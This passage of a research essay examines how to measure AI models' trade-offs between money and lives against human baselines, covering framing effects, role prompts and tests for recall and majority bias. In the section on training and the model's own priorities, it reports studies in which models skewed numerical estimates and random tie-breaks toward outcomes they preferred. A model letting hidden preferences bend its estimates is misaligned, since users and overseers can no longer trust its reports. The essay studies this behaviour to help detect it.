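Marketers write "only $200" to make a price seem lower, so the phrase should make the cheaper flight more appealing. Across 1,024 versions of the question, adding "only" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose that flight in 347, less likely in 429, and changed nothing in 248. An experimenter who tried one version could have reported a human-like framing effect or its opposite.

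Larger changes of wording also affect advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked seven models high-stakes questions that described the same probabilities as either gains or losses, and the description affected the advice of all seven. In conversational prompts, a model's advice differed between the two descriptions 34% of the time, compared with 7% when an identical question was repeated. The rate of change between descriptions was 56.5% for GPT-4o mini, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

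### Do the rates appear in what models do?

Even a rate that stayed the same under every change of wording might describe only how a model answers questionnaires. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with seven models. Their choices between outcomes were very orderly, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. The researchers then gave each model a writing task and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. The model ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others.

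The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, and the confidence interval includes 50%. A plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against the same prompt without it, so the models could have written better. Harmful outcomes, chosen because developers train models to avoid them, made the writing worse. Neither larger gaps in utility nor reasoning on the essay task made a difference. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than no prize.

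Still, a translator may care deeply about famine relief and translate no better when their fee is donated to it. A more direct test would have the model decide who gets help. The researchers also did not use the newest frontier models.

Other results from 2026 are mixed on whether a model's preferences carry over from one setting to another. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate a quantity, and told them that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The estimates leaned toward the side that benefited the good cause, although nobody had asked the models for their preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models' preferences in simple choice tasks did not directly carry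 over to strategic games. According to *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences estimated from choices under uncertainty predict a model's later actions substantially better than the preferences it states. Rates estimated from decisions that resemble the real use are therefore the most likely to hold up.

### Paying fuel to spare animals

*HarvestBench*, the tractor game in which a model can use fuel to spare animals, comes closer to measuring a trade-off rate in such a setting because it also varies how much fuel a swerve takes. When instructed to behave as a moral agent, the models responded to the amount of fuel required roughly as an economist would expect. Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 17% of animals when swerving took 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it took 8. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% at 8 units.

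Neither model reached a switch point, so each one's trade-off rate for an animal's life is above 8 units, from a tank that holds about 200. The researchers could not test much higher amounts, because hitting a rock uses 10 units and driving into rocks would have become the option that used the least.

Without the line that listed morality among the crew's scoring criteria, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over every animal when sparing one took the standard 2 units, so its switch point fell from above 8 to below 2. All six reasoning models in this comparison ran over at least 84% of the animals.

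One can reply that the line changed more than the wording, since it tells the model what the job includes, and people also behave differently when told what their employer cares about. That reply does not apply to the other change, which added four bullet points on how the tractor works. They do not mention animals, but they raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%. Filler text of the same length had no effect. The researchers think the bullet points put the model in the position of an operator following a manual.

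A rerun of the same prompt six weeks later gave a rate of 19.0% for Sonnet 5, up from 17.8%, and 39.4% for Gemini, up from 38.7%. These rates are highly repeatable, but one paragraph of driving instructions can change them tenfold.

### People's answers move too

If instability ruled out comparisons, it would also rule out much of the human evidence. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of respondents chose a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people over a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% chose the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. Answers to surveys on the VSL and person trade-offs also change with the size of the risk reduction, the range of numbers offered, and whether respondents are reminded how much each group would gain. A change of survey method can shift people's answers by at least as much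 as a fall from 6.2 to 1.7.

The fifth view is still partly right, because models and people react to different things. Invisible characters, for example, can change a model's answers but not a person's. A human survey also averages over many people's quirks, whereas one model's quirk affects everyone who consults it.

A chooser's answer should also depend on the circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added morally relevant details to dilemmas about breaking a rule, for example by turning anonymous hostages into the chooser's family. They tested 22 models and surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. The added details made both people and models more willing to break the rule. People shifted most when the person at risk was close to them, by 12 percentage points, while most models shifted most when the text spelled out the good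 consequences.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same kind of answer as people in half of the plain scenarios, but when family or friends were added, the changes in its answers were almost unrelated to the changes in theirs (a correlation of 0.09). A model can therefore match people on one version of a question and differ greatly from them on another.

### How much stability is enough

The stability a comparison needs depends on the size of the gap. Suppose that, on a log scale, wording moves the model's rate with a standard deviation of s_m and the human rate with a standard deviation of s_h. A gap is then larger than wording alone would usually produce if

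|ln(model rate / human rate)| > 2 × √(s_m² + s_h²)

For lives, s_m can be roughly estimated from the median spread that Trhlik and colleagues found across five contexts, a factor of 2.47, or about 0.9 on a natural log scale. Five random draws span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so s_m is about 0.9 / 2.3 ≈ 0.39. If the human figure is the 1:1 rule, which has no error, the gap must exceed a factor of about 2.2 to count as a departure from equality. GPT-4o's original rate of 6.2 would exceed this threshold, and GPT-5's 20:1 on race clearly would, but GPT-4o's rate of 1.7 after the rewording would not.

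If the human figure is the American VSL, s_h matters too. Treating the defensible range of $2 million to $14 million as four standard deviations gives s_h ≈ 0.49. A model whose dollars per death varied as much as its exchange rates would then have to differ from the human figure by a factor of about 3.5 to count as different. For Gemma 4 31B on travel time, formatting alone could explain a gap of only about 6%.

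The fifth view is right that model rates are too unstable to compare when the gaps between lives are small, but some larger gaps can still be informative. To find out whether a gap is informative, a researcher has to put the question to both the model and people in several wordings, including one that says who dies and one that allows a neutral answer, with the options in both orders. The researcher can then compare the model's range of rates with the human range.

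Newer models meet this standard for some goods but not yet for lives. On the value of clean water, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every check that had enough data, while an older, smaller model had no switch point. Sauter and Schirmer found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models shift less with context than their predecessors, though models that shift less are not always closer to people. On lives, the factor of 2.47 comes from a set of models that includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the most-cited rates by race come from one-token answers to a single template. Nobody seems to have published results from nostalgebraist's rewording for a model released in 2026, although it needs only a small change to public code.

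## Which baseline fits depends on the role in which the model answers

A model's trade-off rate is unreliable if it changes when blank lines are added or options are reordered, because those edits don't change the stakes of the question. But a prompt that makes the model a driver, a doctor or a transport department changes whose life and whose money are involved, and people in those positions give different answers too. Before calling a shift in the model's rate a fault, a researcher has to ask whether people's answers would also have shifted.

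Experiments put models in roughly four roles, and each calls for a different baseline.

| Role | Baseline for money against risk | Baseline for some people against others |
|---|---|---|
| The model speaks for itself | No human figure fits well | Person trade-off answers, or the 1:1 rule |
| It imitates a typical person | A matched survey of that population | The same survey, with person trade-off questions |
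| It advises one person about that person's own risk | That person's own choices or, failing those, a VSL for people with a similar income | Does not arise |
| It allocates for a public body | The body's published figure | Person trade-off answers from the people the body serves, within the law |

A model that answers as itself pays nothing and bears no risk, like a respondent in a person trade-off survey. But those surveys do not ask about money, and in surveys that do, the money belongs to someone. A dollar figure from a model in this role can therefore indicate an order of magnitude at most.

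When a model imitates a typical person, as GPT-5.4 did when instructed to answer as an adult American, the right baseline is that population's answers, even if those answers are unwise. A model that advises a user should go by that user's preferences, because the user pays and bears the risk. A model that works for a public body should apply that body's published rules.

### Choosing for oneself and choosing for a patient

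Doctors give different answers when they choose for themselves than when they advise patients. Peter Ubel and colleagues surveyed two representative samples of US primary care physicians for *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves* (2011). Each physician read about an illness with two treatments, one of which gave a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. Physicians were randomly assigned to say either which treatment they would choose as the patient or which they would recommend.

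| Illness | Physicians | Chose the deadlier treatment for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 242 | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Avian flu | 698 | 62.9% | 48.5% |

Physicians' odds of picking the deadlier treatment were 1.9 times as high when choosing for themselves as when advising a patient in the cancer case, and 1.8 times as high in the flu case. Those who advised flu patients split almost evenly, so as a group they were nearly indifferent between the two treatments. Each scenario had only one pair of treatments, though, so the data don't show how much extra risk of death the physicians would accept to avoid the side effects.

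Neither column is obviously the right baseline for a model that advises patients. A model that matched the recommendations would advise as doctors do. But doctors know the side effects well, and a patient who knew as much might also prefer to avoid them. If the model's job is to serve the patient's own preferences, the best baseline is what well-informed patients choose for themselves. These physicians' choices for themselves are only a rough substitute.

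In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked 2,399 members of the public to imagine themselves in one of four roles and to decide about a vaccine against a deadly flu and chemotherapy for a slow-growing cancer. This design closely resembles a role prompt.

| Imagined role | Chose the vaccine | Chose chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 48% | 60% |
| Parent deciding for a child | 57% | 72% |
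| Medical director writing guidelines | 63% | 68% |
| Physician with one patient | 73% | 68% |

Many people refuse a treatment that carries a risk even when doing nothing is more dangerous. This tendency was weaker in people who were responsible for somebody else. A model that plays a physician and chooses the vaccine 73% of the time would exactly match people in the same role, but it would seem to choose the vaccine far too often if a researcher compared it with the patients.

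People who imagine being physicians can also recommend a treatment more often than they would accept it themselves, while real physicians recommend it less often. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* describes an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of benefit. Among healthy people, 10% would accept it for themselves and 21% would recommend it to patients if they were physicians. Among physicians, 7% would accept it and 3% would recommend it. For a model in a physician's role, real physicians are therefore a better baseline than members of the public who imagine being physicians.

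The difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others varies with the type of decision, so no single factor converts one into the other. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference in risk-taking. In medical decisions, people took less risk for others, by 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48). They took more risk for others in decisions about relationships, by 0.57, and there was no difference in decisions about money, which nearly always involved small sums. Correcting for studies that may be missing from the literature cuts the medical effect to 0.19. The shifts among Ubel's physicians are 0.32 and 0.35 on the same scale, though the meta-analysis left out studies of advice.

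### Drivers, citizens and taxpayers

People also give safety substantially more weight when they answer as citizens than when they answer as consumers. Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2017, *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?*) found this in five choice experiments that asked people to trade travel time against safety, either as drivers choosing a route or as citizens judging routes and policies for everyone.

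In the master's thesis *Scrutinizing Consumer-Citizen Duality Towards Safety and Travel Time Trade-offs*, Nisa (2018) tried this with motorbike taxi users in Jakarta. As passengers, they accepted 5.9 extra minutes of travel to avoid one casualty a year when the options also differed in fare, and 12.5 minutes when they did not. As citizens choosing between speed-limit policies, they accepted 16.7 minutes. The direction agrees with the Dutch result, but the 16.7 is very uncertain because it comes from dividing by the citizens' weight on travel time, which was not statistically significant.

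Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, in *The consumer-citizen duality* (2018), asked respondents why they had chosen differently in the two roles. Some explanations concern how drivers see their own risk, which they think is trivial, below average or under their control. Others concern what governments owe people, such as the explanation that if the state makes every road safe, drivers can take the fastest one without worrying.

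These two kinds of explanation lead to different baselines for a model that works for a transport department. If drivers underestimate the danger, a VSL estimated from their choices is too low, and the citizens' answers correct it. If drivers see the danger accurately but expect more of the state, their choices remain the right guide for advising a driver, but a department has reason to spend more per death prevented than drivers would.

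Older surveys seem to contradict this. Svensson and Vredin Johansson (2007) report in *Willingness to Pay for Private and Public Safety* that studies almost always found people would pay less for a public reduction in risk than for a private one. Those surveys asked respondents how much of their own money they would pay, often through a new tax, whereas the Jakarta citizens gave up only time.

An experiment in Denmark shows how much the tax matters. Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *The value of mortality risk reductions*, gave 1,200 people the same ten choices in six different frames, with 200 people in each. The choices involved cutting the yearly risk of dying in traffic, which was 4 in 100,000, by 1, 2 or 3 in 100,000 at a yearly cost of 100 to 5,000 kroner.

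| What respondents chose | VSL, million kroner |
|---|---|
| Safety equipment for their own household | 34 |
| Safer roads, paid for by a tax | 27 |
| The same, with the number of deaths avoided also stated | 42 |
| The same, but everyone else pays exactly what the safety is worth to them | 57 |
| The same as the 42 case, but respondents predict what most Danes would choose | 20 |

The values in the table range from about $3.6 million to $10 million at 2013 exchange rates. The gap between household equipment and the tax-funded roads in the second row could be due to chance. The rise from 42 to 57 is too large to be due to chance, and Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues attribute it to consideration for others. In their explanation, respondents held back because they didn't want to force a tax on people they thought cared less about safety. But the others cared just as much, since their own answers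 averaged 42, not the predicted 20.

That last comparison matters for any model that imitates a typical person. Human answers to "What would most Danes choose?" and "You are a Dane. Which do you choose?" differ by a factor of two, although the questions seem equivalent. A model that predicts people accurately should give 42 to both, while a model that copies people's predictions would give 20 to the first.

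### Named victims

People's tendency to give more to one named victim than to anonymous ones is small at best. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found a correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explains about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people help. The effect appeared mainly with a single victim, or in appeals that showed, for instance, a photograph of a poor child. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in a database of replications, lists one failed replication of the best-known experiment, with an estimated effect of zero.

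So naming a person in the prompt should probably make little difference to a model whose trade-offs match people's. The probability of death matters much more, because the value of a statistical life is estimated from risk reductions of around 1 in 100,000, while a named patient who will die without a drug faces a risk close to 100%.

### What to match before comparing

A comparison needs the same conditions on both sides, and the human evidence shows roughly how far each one can move the figure.

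- **Who bears the risk.** In Ubel's survey, physicians had nearly twice the odds of accepting the deadlier treatment when the life was their own.
- **Who pays.** In a Swedish survey of 2,667 people, Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, offered measures that would halve the risk of an accident for cyclists and pedestrians. People would pay 7.9 kronor a month for a warning app bought privately and 10.8 for the same app funded by tax. For lights it was the other way round, 18.8 for better ones on the bicycle or clothing and 12.9 for better ones along the path.
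- **Size of the risk and how the question expresses it.** Stated values rise too little with the size of the cut. People also respond much more strongly to deaths avoided than to the equivalent change in risk, as Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *An investigation into procedure (in)variance in the valuation of mortality risk reductions*, found. A model that hears "one expected death" needs a human baseline that uses those words.
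- **Income and country.** The average VSL is about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in rich ones, according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*.
- **Year's prices.** The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. The method is the same, and only prices and real incomes have changed.
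- **Identified or statistical lives.** The probability of death matters more here than the name.
- **Years of life left.** A cost-per-QALY limit counts them and a VSL usually does not. The OECD advises against adjusting a VSL for age because the evidence is too weak. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that doubled the figure for children, and withdrew it in February 2026 with a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

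### One switch point, four verdicts

Suppose a model switches at $4 million per death prevented, in 2025 dollars.

| Baseline | Figure | $4 million is |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation, 2025 | $14.2 million | Too low, at 28% of the figure |
| OECD, world | $2.7 million in 2022 prices, about $3.0 million in 2025 | Too high by a third |
| NICE limit of £30,000 per QALY, times 40 years | £1.2 million, or about $1.6 million | Too high by a factor of 2.6 |
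| Nord's person trade-off rule for a considerable illness | 10 to 15 cures per life | Not comparable |

A highway agency that followed the model's advice would not build a crash barrier that costs $10 million per death prevented, even though the barrier passes the department's test.

The same model would spend too much in an English hospital. At £30,000 ($39,000) per QALY, the $4 million it spends to save one person could buy about 103 years of healthy life for other patients. If the person saved has 40 healthy years ahead, the hospital's patients lose a net 63 years. Discounted at NICE's rate, the 40 years are worth about $830,000, so the model's figure is almost five times too high.

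The person trade-off gives no money figure, but researchers can use it to check the model's consistency. If one life is worth 10 to 15 cures, a model that would pay $4 million to prevent a death should pay between about $270,000 and $400,000 for a cure. Researchers can separately ask the model how much it would pay for a cure. An answer of $20,000 would imply 200 cures per life, far more than people give.

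Other human figures are close to $4 million. Rheinberger, Schläpfer and Lobsiger (2016), in *A Novel Approach to Estimating the Demand Value of Road Safety*, asked people in Switzerland how much public spending on road safety should rise, and their answers imply about $4.5 million per life. The model's figure also falls within the $2 million to $14 million range that the research can support for a death in the United States. It is too low for an American regulator because it is below the regulator's published figure, but this doesn't show that it is wrong about what Americans want.

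Pega and colleagues took a VSL of 156 times income per head from the US health department's figure. At that multiple, $4 million is also the right VSL for a country with an income of about $25,600 per head.

### Whose population

The matching list doesn't settle which people the human figure should come from. One answer is the user's own country, because its people pay for the safety and live with the danger. The OECD recommends starting from the smallest country group that contains the country, or from good local studies where they exist. Even then, "the typical person" could mean someone with the mean income or someone with the median income. The median US household has 80% of the mean disposable income, so its VSL is nearer $6.8 million than $8.5 million.

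A model with users everywhere could use a world figure instead, so that it doesn't value a Tanzanian's safety at a small fraction of a Luxembourger's. But no survey has covered the whole world, and the OECD's world estimate depends on whether people or countries are weighted equally. For OECD members, the estimate is $7.1 million when people are weighted equally and $7.7 million when countries are, and the gap is larger for the world.

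Expert answers may be the better baseline because experts know the budgets and the side effects, and the Danish respondents' poor guesses about one another make public answers look less dependable. But Ubel's physicians recommended treatments they would not have taken themselves, and the global disease estimates moved away from expert panels, toward surveys of the public.

For three of the four roles, the baseline is mostly clear. A model imitating a population should be compared with that population, a model advising a user with that user's preferences, and a model answering for a public body with the residents who pay and bear the risk. The right baseline is still disputed when a model speaks for itself, because it acts for no one else and belongs to no population. Researchers testing this role should compare the model with more than one population and report every result.

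### A range or one number

Because many figures are defensible, comparing a model with a range is fairer than comparing it with any single value. The Danish survey alone gave values from 20 to 57 million kroner, depending on how it framed the same ten choices. A model whose value falls within that range has not clearly departed from what people want.

A range is a poor baseline if it mixes roles, though. A range from the discounted NICE value of $830,000 to the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million would include the model's $4 million, yet that figure is too high for the hospital and too low for the highway agency. *Two numbers, one decision*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, makes a similar argument about deaths from climate change. Two standard methods can give values for the same deaths that differ about tenfold, because economists designed them for different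 decisions.

The range should therefore depend on the role. For a US highway agency, it might run from the OECD's American figure, about $9.4 million in 2025 prices, to the department's $14.2 million. The model's $4 million is well below that range. For a body that serves the whole world, scaling the OECD's confidence interval for income and inflation gives about $2.0 million to $3.9 million, and the model's figure is just above it. The highway agency still needs a single number for its daily work.

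## What a gap between model and people would indicate

Suppose the model that switches at $4 million per death prevented advises the highway agency, and it still switches at $4 million when the question is reworded in several ways. The agency knows the rate is less than half of what the role calls for, but not why. If the model is repeating an old official figure, the agency needs to correct the price year. If the model misread the question, the agency needs a clearer prompt. If the model gives safety less weight than Americans do, the agency may need a different model.

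### Level, structure and spread

A gap in level means the model's rate is several times higher or lower than people's. A gap in structure means the model's choices depend on different features than people's do. A gap in spread means the model gives one answer where people disagree. A model could have a gap in level without the other two, or the other two without a gap in level. For example, a model that valued every prevented death at $8 million might match the American average without reflecting that richer people pay more for safety, or that neighbours with the same income disagree about what it is worth.

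To test whether sampling error could explain a gap in level, a researcher can redraw the human respondents and the questions at random many times, compute the ratio of the model's rate to the human rate each time, and check whether the middle 95% of the ratios excludes 1. Asking the model more often doesn't make up for a small human sample. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that a large number of simulated answers can make a systematically wrong estimate look precise, and proposes expressing a model's accuracy as the number of real respondents it can replace. A model that could replace 50 respondents would leave an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way on an evenly split question, however many answers it produced.

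A model can differ from the median person and still fall within the normal range of human answers, so the two need separate tests. Suppose the median respondent would pay $700 for a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk and the middle half would pay between $200 and $2,000. A large enough sample could show that a model at $1,400 differs from the median, even though more than a quarter of respondents would pay more than the model. Some of the human range is noise, which researchers can separate from real disagreement by asking each person twice, as in the life-stories study.

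To test whether a model weighs the features of a choice as people do, a researcher can split the human sample in half at random and estimate the weight of each feature in each half. If the model's weights differ from one half's by more than the two halves differ from each other, sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Repeating the comparison by income, age or country would show whether the model resembles one group more than the average. These tests are needed even when the model and people agree on average. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models with people in five countries and found that high agreement on single questions did not guarantee that a model's answers to different questions were related in the same way as people's. Similarly, GPT-4o's value of travel time was close to the human value on average but too high for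 low earners.

To compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread among people, we can calculate how likely the model's answers would be if it drew them at the human rates. If physicians split 18 to 7 on a dilemma, a model answering at those rates would give the same recommendation ten times out of ten only about 4% of the time. Ten identical answers on one dilemma would therefore be weak evidence that the model's answers vary less than the physicians' do, but the same result on twenty dilemmas would be overwhelming evidence.

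### Do models flatten differences between people?

The best recent evidence on whether models' answers vary as much as people's concerns life satisfaction, not trade-off rates. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six current models the profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories and had them predict each person's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. Within income groups, people's answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17. The models' were 24% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 60% (GPT-5.6 Luna) smaller. But all six models reproduced the pattern that satisfaction varies more among poor people than among most richer groups.

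Even the best possible predictor would show some of this compression, because the prompt asked for the person's most likely answer and a profile explains only part of why people differ. If the profile explained 40% of the variance, the best predictions would have a standard deviation about 0.63 times the human one (√0.4). Ordinary regressions compressed the answers too. To test whether a model has lost diversity, researchers should therefore compare its spread with that of a simple statistical predictor as well as with the raw human spread.

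Differences between countries can also shrink. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared four older models with 64,000 people in 64 countries. After adjustment for income, health and other personal features, people's satisfaction ranged by country from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level, and Llama 3.3 70B's within 0.2, even though the prompt named the country. The models also gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom, and three of the four gave too much to education.

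Yet Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that models exaggerate how well group membership predicts people's answers. In the United States, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Arithmetic accounts for only part of the conflict between the two findings. If answers within each group become nearly identical, group membership explains a larger share of the remaining variation, even if the groups move closer together. But Chen and colleagues also found gaps between groups that were two to four times too large. Whether models shrink or widen these gaps probably depends on the topic, and nobody has shown which they do for money and risk. A model could therefore give Luxembourgers and Tanzanians nearly the same VSL or put them even further apart than the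 OECD does.

### Six explanations and how to tell them apart

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls published figures | Rates cluster at official numbers and barely move with income or the size of the risk | Invented currencies, unusual risks, unpublished surveys |
| It misreads the scenario | The gap is largest where the text leaves something out | State every outcome and have the model restate who pays and who dies |
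| The answer format biases it | The gap changes with order, labels or the choice of scale | Vary the format for people and model alike |
| It overstates the majority view | Too little spread, but a median close to people's | Ask for the whole distribution of answers |
| Training taught it to refuse to price lives, or to treat groups equally | Refusals or 1:1 answers for lives, ordinary prices for other goods | Compare the model before and after this training |
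| It holds a stable priority of its own | The same lean in every wording and role, even when nobody asks for its preference | Paired tasks in which the preference should make no difference |

More than one explanation for a gap can be true of the same model. Researchers should run the easiest tests first, such as swapping the order of the options, because if the gap then disappears, option order is enough to explain it.

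### Recall

Models know official statistics well enough that their VSL answers could plausibly be recalled from them. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for US economic data without internet access. It gave quarterly unemployment and consumer price inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but missed many of the short-term swings in economic growth. Its growth figures also blended the first published number with later revisions, whichever one the prompt requested. A model that mixed up price years in a similar way could show a gap in VSL without having any unusual attitude to risk. For example, if it used EPA's 2006-dollar figure today, its VSL would be about a third too low.

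In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models on 1,300 past events from a prediction market. Recall was strongest for elections and economics. When the models misremembered similar past events, their forecasts for new ones were considerably worse than when they remembered nothing. If that carries over to trade-off rates, a model that misremembers a VSL would give worse rates than one that remembers none.

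*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) suggests testing for memorization by checking whether a model's accuracy is concentrated where its recall is strong. For VSLs, that would mean testing whether the model matches people only in countries whose official figure it can recite. This is a better check than asking the model where its number comes from, since a model may have absorbed a finding whose source it can't name. In *EconCausal* (2025), closed models could name the title, an author and the journal of the study behind a question 23% of the time, and naming the study did not reliably go with answering correctly. Telling a model to ignore what it remembers doesn't work either, according to research cited in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*.

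Three kinds of new question would make recall harder:

- **An invented currency.** Suppose income per head in an imaginary country is 600 dorels. At the multiple of 156 that Pega and colleagues derived from US figures, the VSL would be about 94,000 dorels. A model that says 13 million is quoting an American number.
- **An unusual risk**, such as a collapsing cave roof on a tourist trail. People need to answer the same question, because they may value different causes of death differently.
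- **An unpublished survey.** The life-stories survey of Abdel Haq and colleagues met this condition, and *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies the same idea to official statistics by collecting the models' estimates before the release date.

The unpublished survey is the strongest of these, because a model could remember the multiple of 156 and apply it to dorels. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that made-up quantities don't isolate a model from what it has learned. They gave models fabricated research that linked life satisfaction to things like hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. Three of the four models gave intermediate predictions for intermediate descriptions that the research had not covered. A model may similarly treat dorels as a kind of dollar, so the prompt should specify what a dorel buys.

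### Misreading, format and the majority

A misreading can show up in the model's explanation, such as the suspicion of free money that Cedro and colleagues found. Researchers can add control questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to adopt a free measure that saves a life, and exclude people and models that get them wrong. Stating who dies sharply reduced GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives, which suggests that misreading caused much of that gap.

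Question format has misled researchers since the first surveys of models. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the order of the options dominated models' answers to a US census survey. After correcting for order, the answers still did not resemble those of any human population. Models appeared most similar to whichever subgroups had the most evenly spread answers. Libovický found that letting a model reason first, or drawing its answer at random instead of taking the most likely one, could also change how similar it looked to people.

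The majority explanation has a simple derivation, which Li, Li and Qiu (2025) set out in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. Let a share p of people hold one of two opinions, and let the model give that opinion with probability q. The chance that its answer matches a randomly chosen person's is

r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

When more than half of people give the same answer, a model matches the most people by giving that answer every time. With a 70% majority, this matches 70% of people, while copying the 70:30 split matches only 58%. Training that rewards likely answers could therefore remove minority views without anyone intending it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found the predicted pattern in 1,618 everyday dilemmas. Models' judgments were close to people's where people agreed. Where people divided almost evenly, GPT models' share of "acceptable" judgments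 differed from people's by about 34 percentage points, often because the models gave one verdict nearly every time.

As the price of the crash barriers rises, the majority answer changes from yes to no at the price where half the people say no. A model that always gave the majority answer would switch at the same price, so its median would match people's. A tendency to follow the majority can therefore explain a missing spread, but not a median rate four times too high. It could also produce a false gap if the human baseline is a mean instead of a median.

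A researcher can check whether a model has information about human disagreement by asking it to estimate how many people out of 100 would say yes to a trade-off. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that this recovers the spread of human answers much better than asking for one simulated answer at a time. If the estimated split is accurate, the model has information about disagreement that its single answers don't show.

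### Training or a priority of the model's own

Developers first train a "base" model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. A gap that appears only after the second stage probably comes from that stage. Nobody seems to have run this comparison for refusals to price lives, and results from related tests vary. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models already contain a structure resembling human moral categories, which later training alters but does not create. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), later training moved Llama toward letting personal preferences override cultural norms and moved DeepSeek and Mistral the other way. To predict a gap from later training, researchers therefore need to specify which training and the direction of its effect.

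The comparison is also easy to get wrong, because a base model continues text and may not treat a question as something to answer. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether the open model OLMo 3 breaks rules more readily when it acts than when it judges. The base model put 4.1 percentage points more probability on the rule-breaking option when acting. The difference was still 2.4 points in control scenarios without temptation, so more than half of the apparent effect came from addressing the model as "you". Questions about lives need the same controls. Outsiders can't run the test on closed models, because their base versions are not public.

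A stable priority is the hardest explanation to establish, because it has to pass all the other tests and also appear in contexts where it is unwanted. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) offers some evidence for general priorities, finding that three models consistently favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection in everyday dilemmas. Priorities between countries look much less stable. Trhlik and colleagues found that 37% of pairs of writing contexts led to significantly different country preferences, though they could not tell whether the model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user wanted.

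It would help to ask a model separately what is right, what most people would choose and what it would choose itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models the first two questions and finds that the answers diverge, by an amount that varies with training and model size. If a model predicts the human VSL correctly but its own choices imply a value three times as high, the gap does not come from a mistake about people.

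The other design comes from *Value Leakage*. In one of its experiments, users asked a model to break a tie between two leisure activities at random, and several models more often picked the activity they had rated higher. A version for lives could ask how many deaths a crash barrier would prevent, using two prompts with the same evidence about the road. In the first, the city builds the barrier if the estimate is above three. In the second, a fund for small projects pays for it only if the estimate is below three. If a model gives higher estimates in the first prompt, its preference for the barrier is affecting them.

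### Agreement needs explaining too

A model that gives a VSL of $13.7 million matches the US Department of Transportation's figure, but it may only be repeating that figure. The match is weak evidence of how the model would schedule road repairs when nobody mentions a VSL. The tests for recall therefore apply to agreement as much as to gaps.

A match between model and people is also weak evidence if a simple rule does as well. Chen and colleagues compared models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographic features. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest simple baseline. For the VSL, the obvious baseline is a fixed multiple of income. If a model predicts people's payments no better than this rule, its predictions don't show that it captures what they want.

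A model can match people by repeating their mistakes. Many people offer to pay only a little more for a much larger cut in risk. A model that did the same would match them exactly, but it would recommend too little safety on one question or too much on another. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest testing models on problems where the best decision is known and people often rely on rules of thumb. If a model comes closer to the best decision than people do on those problems, its agreement with them elsewhere is more likely to reflect their preferences than their mistakes.

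### A warning or an improvement

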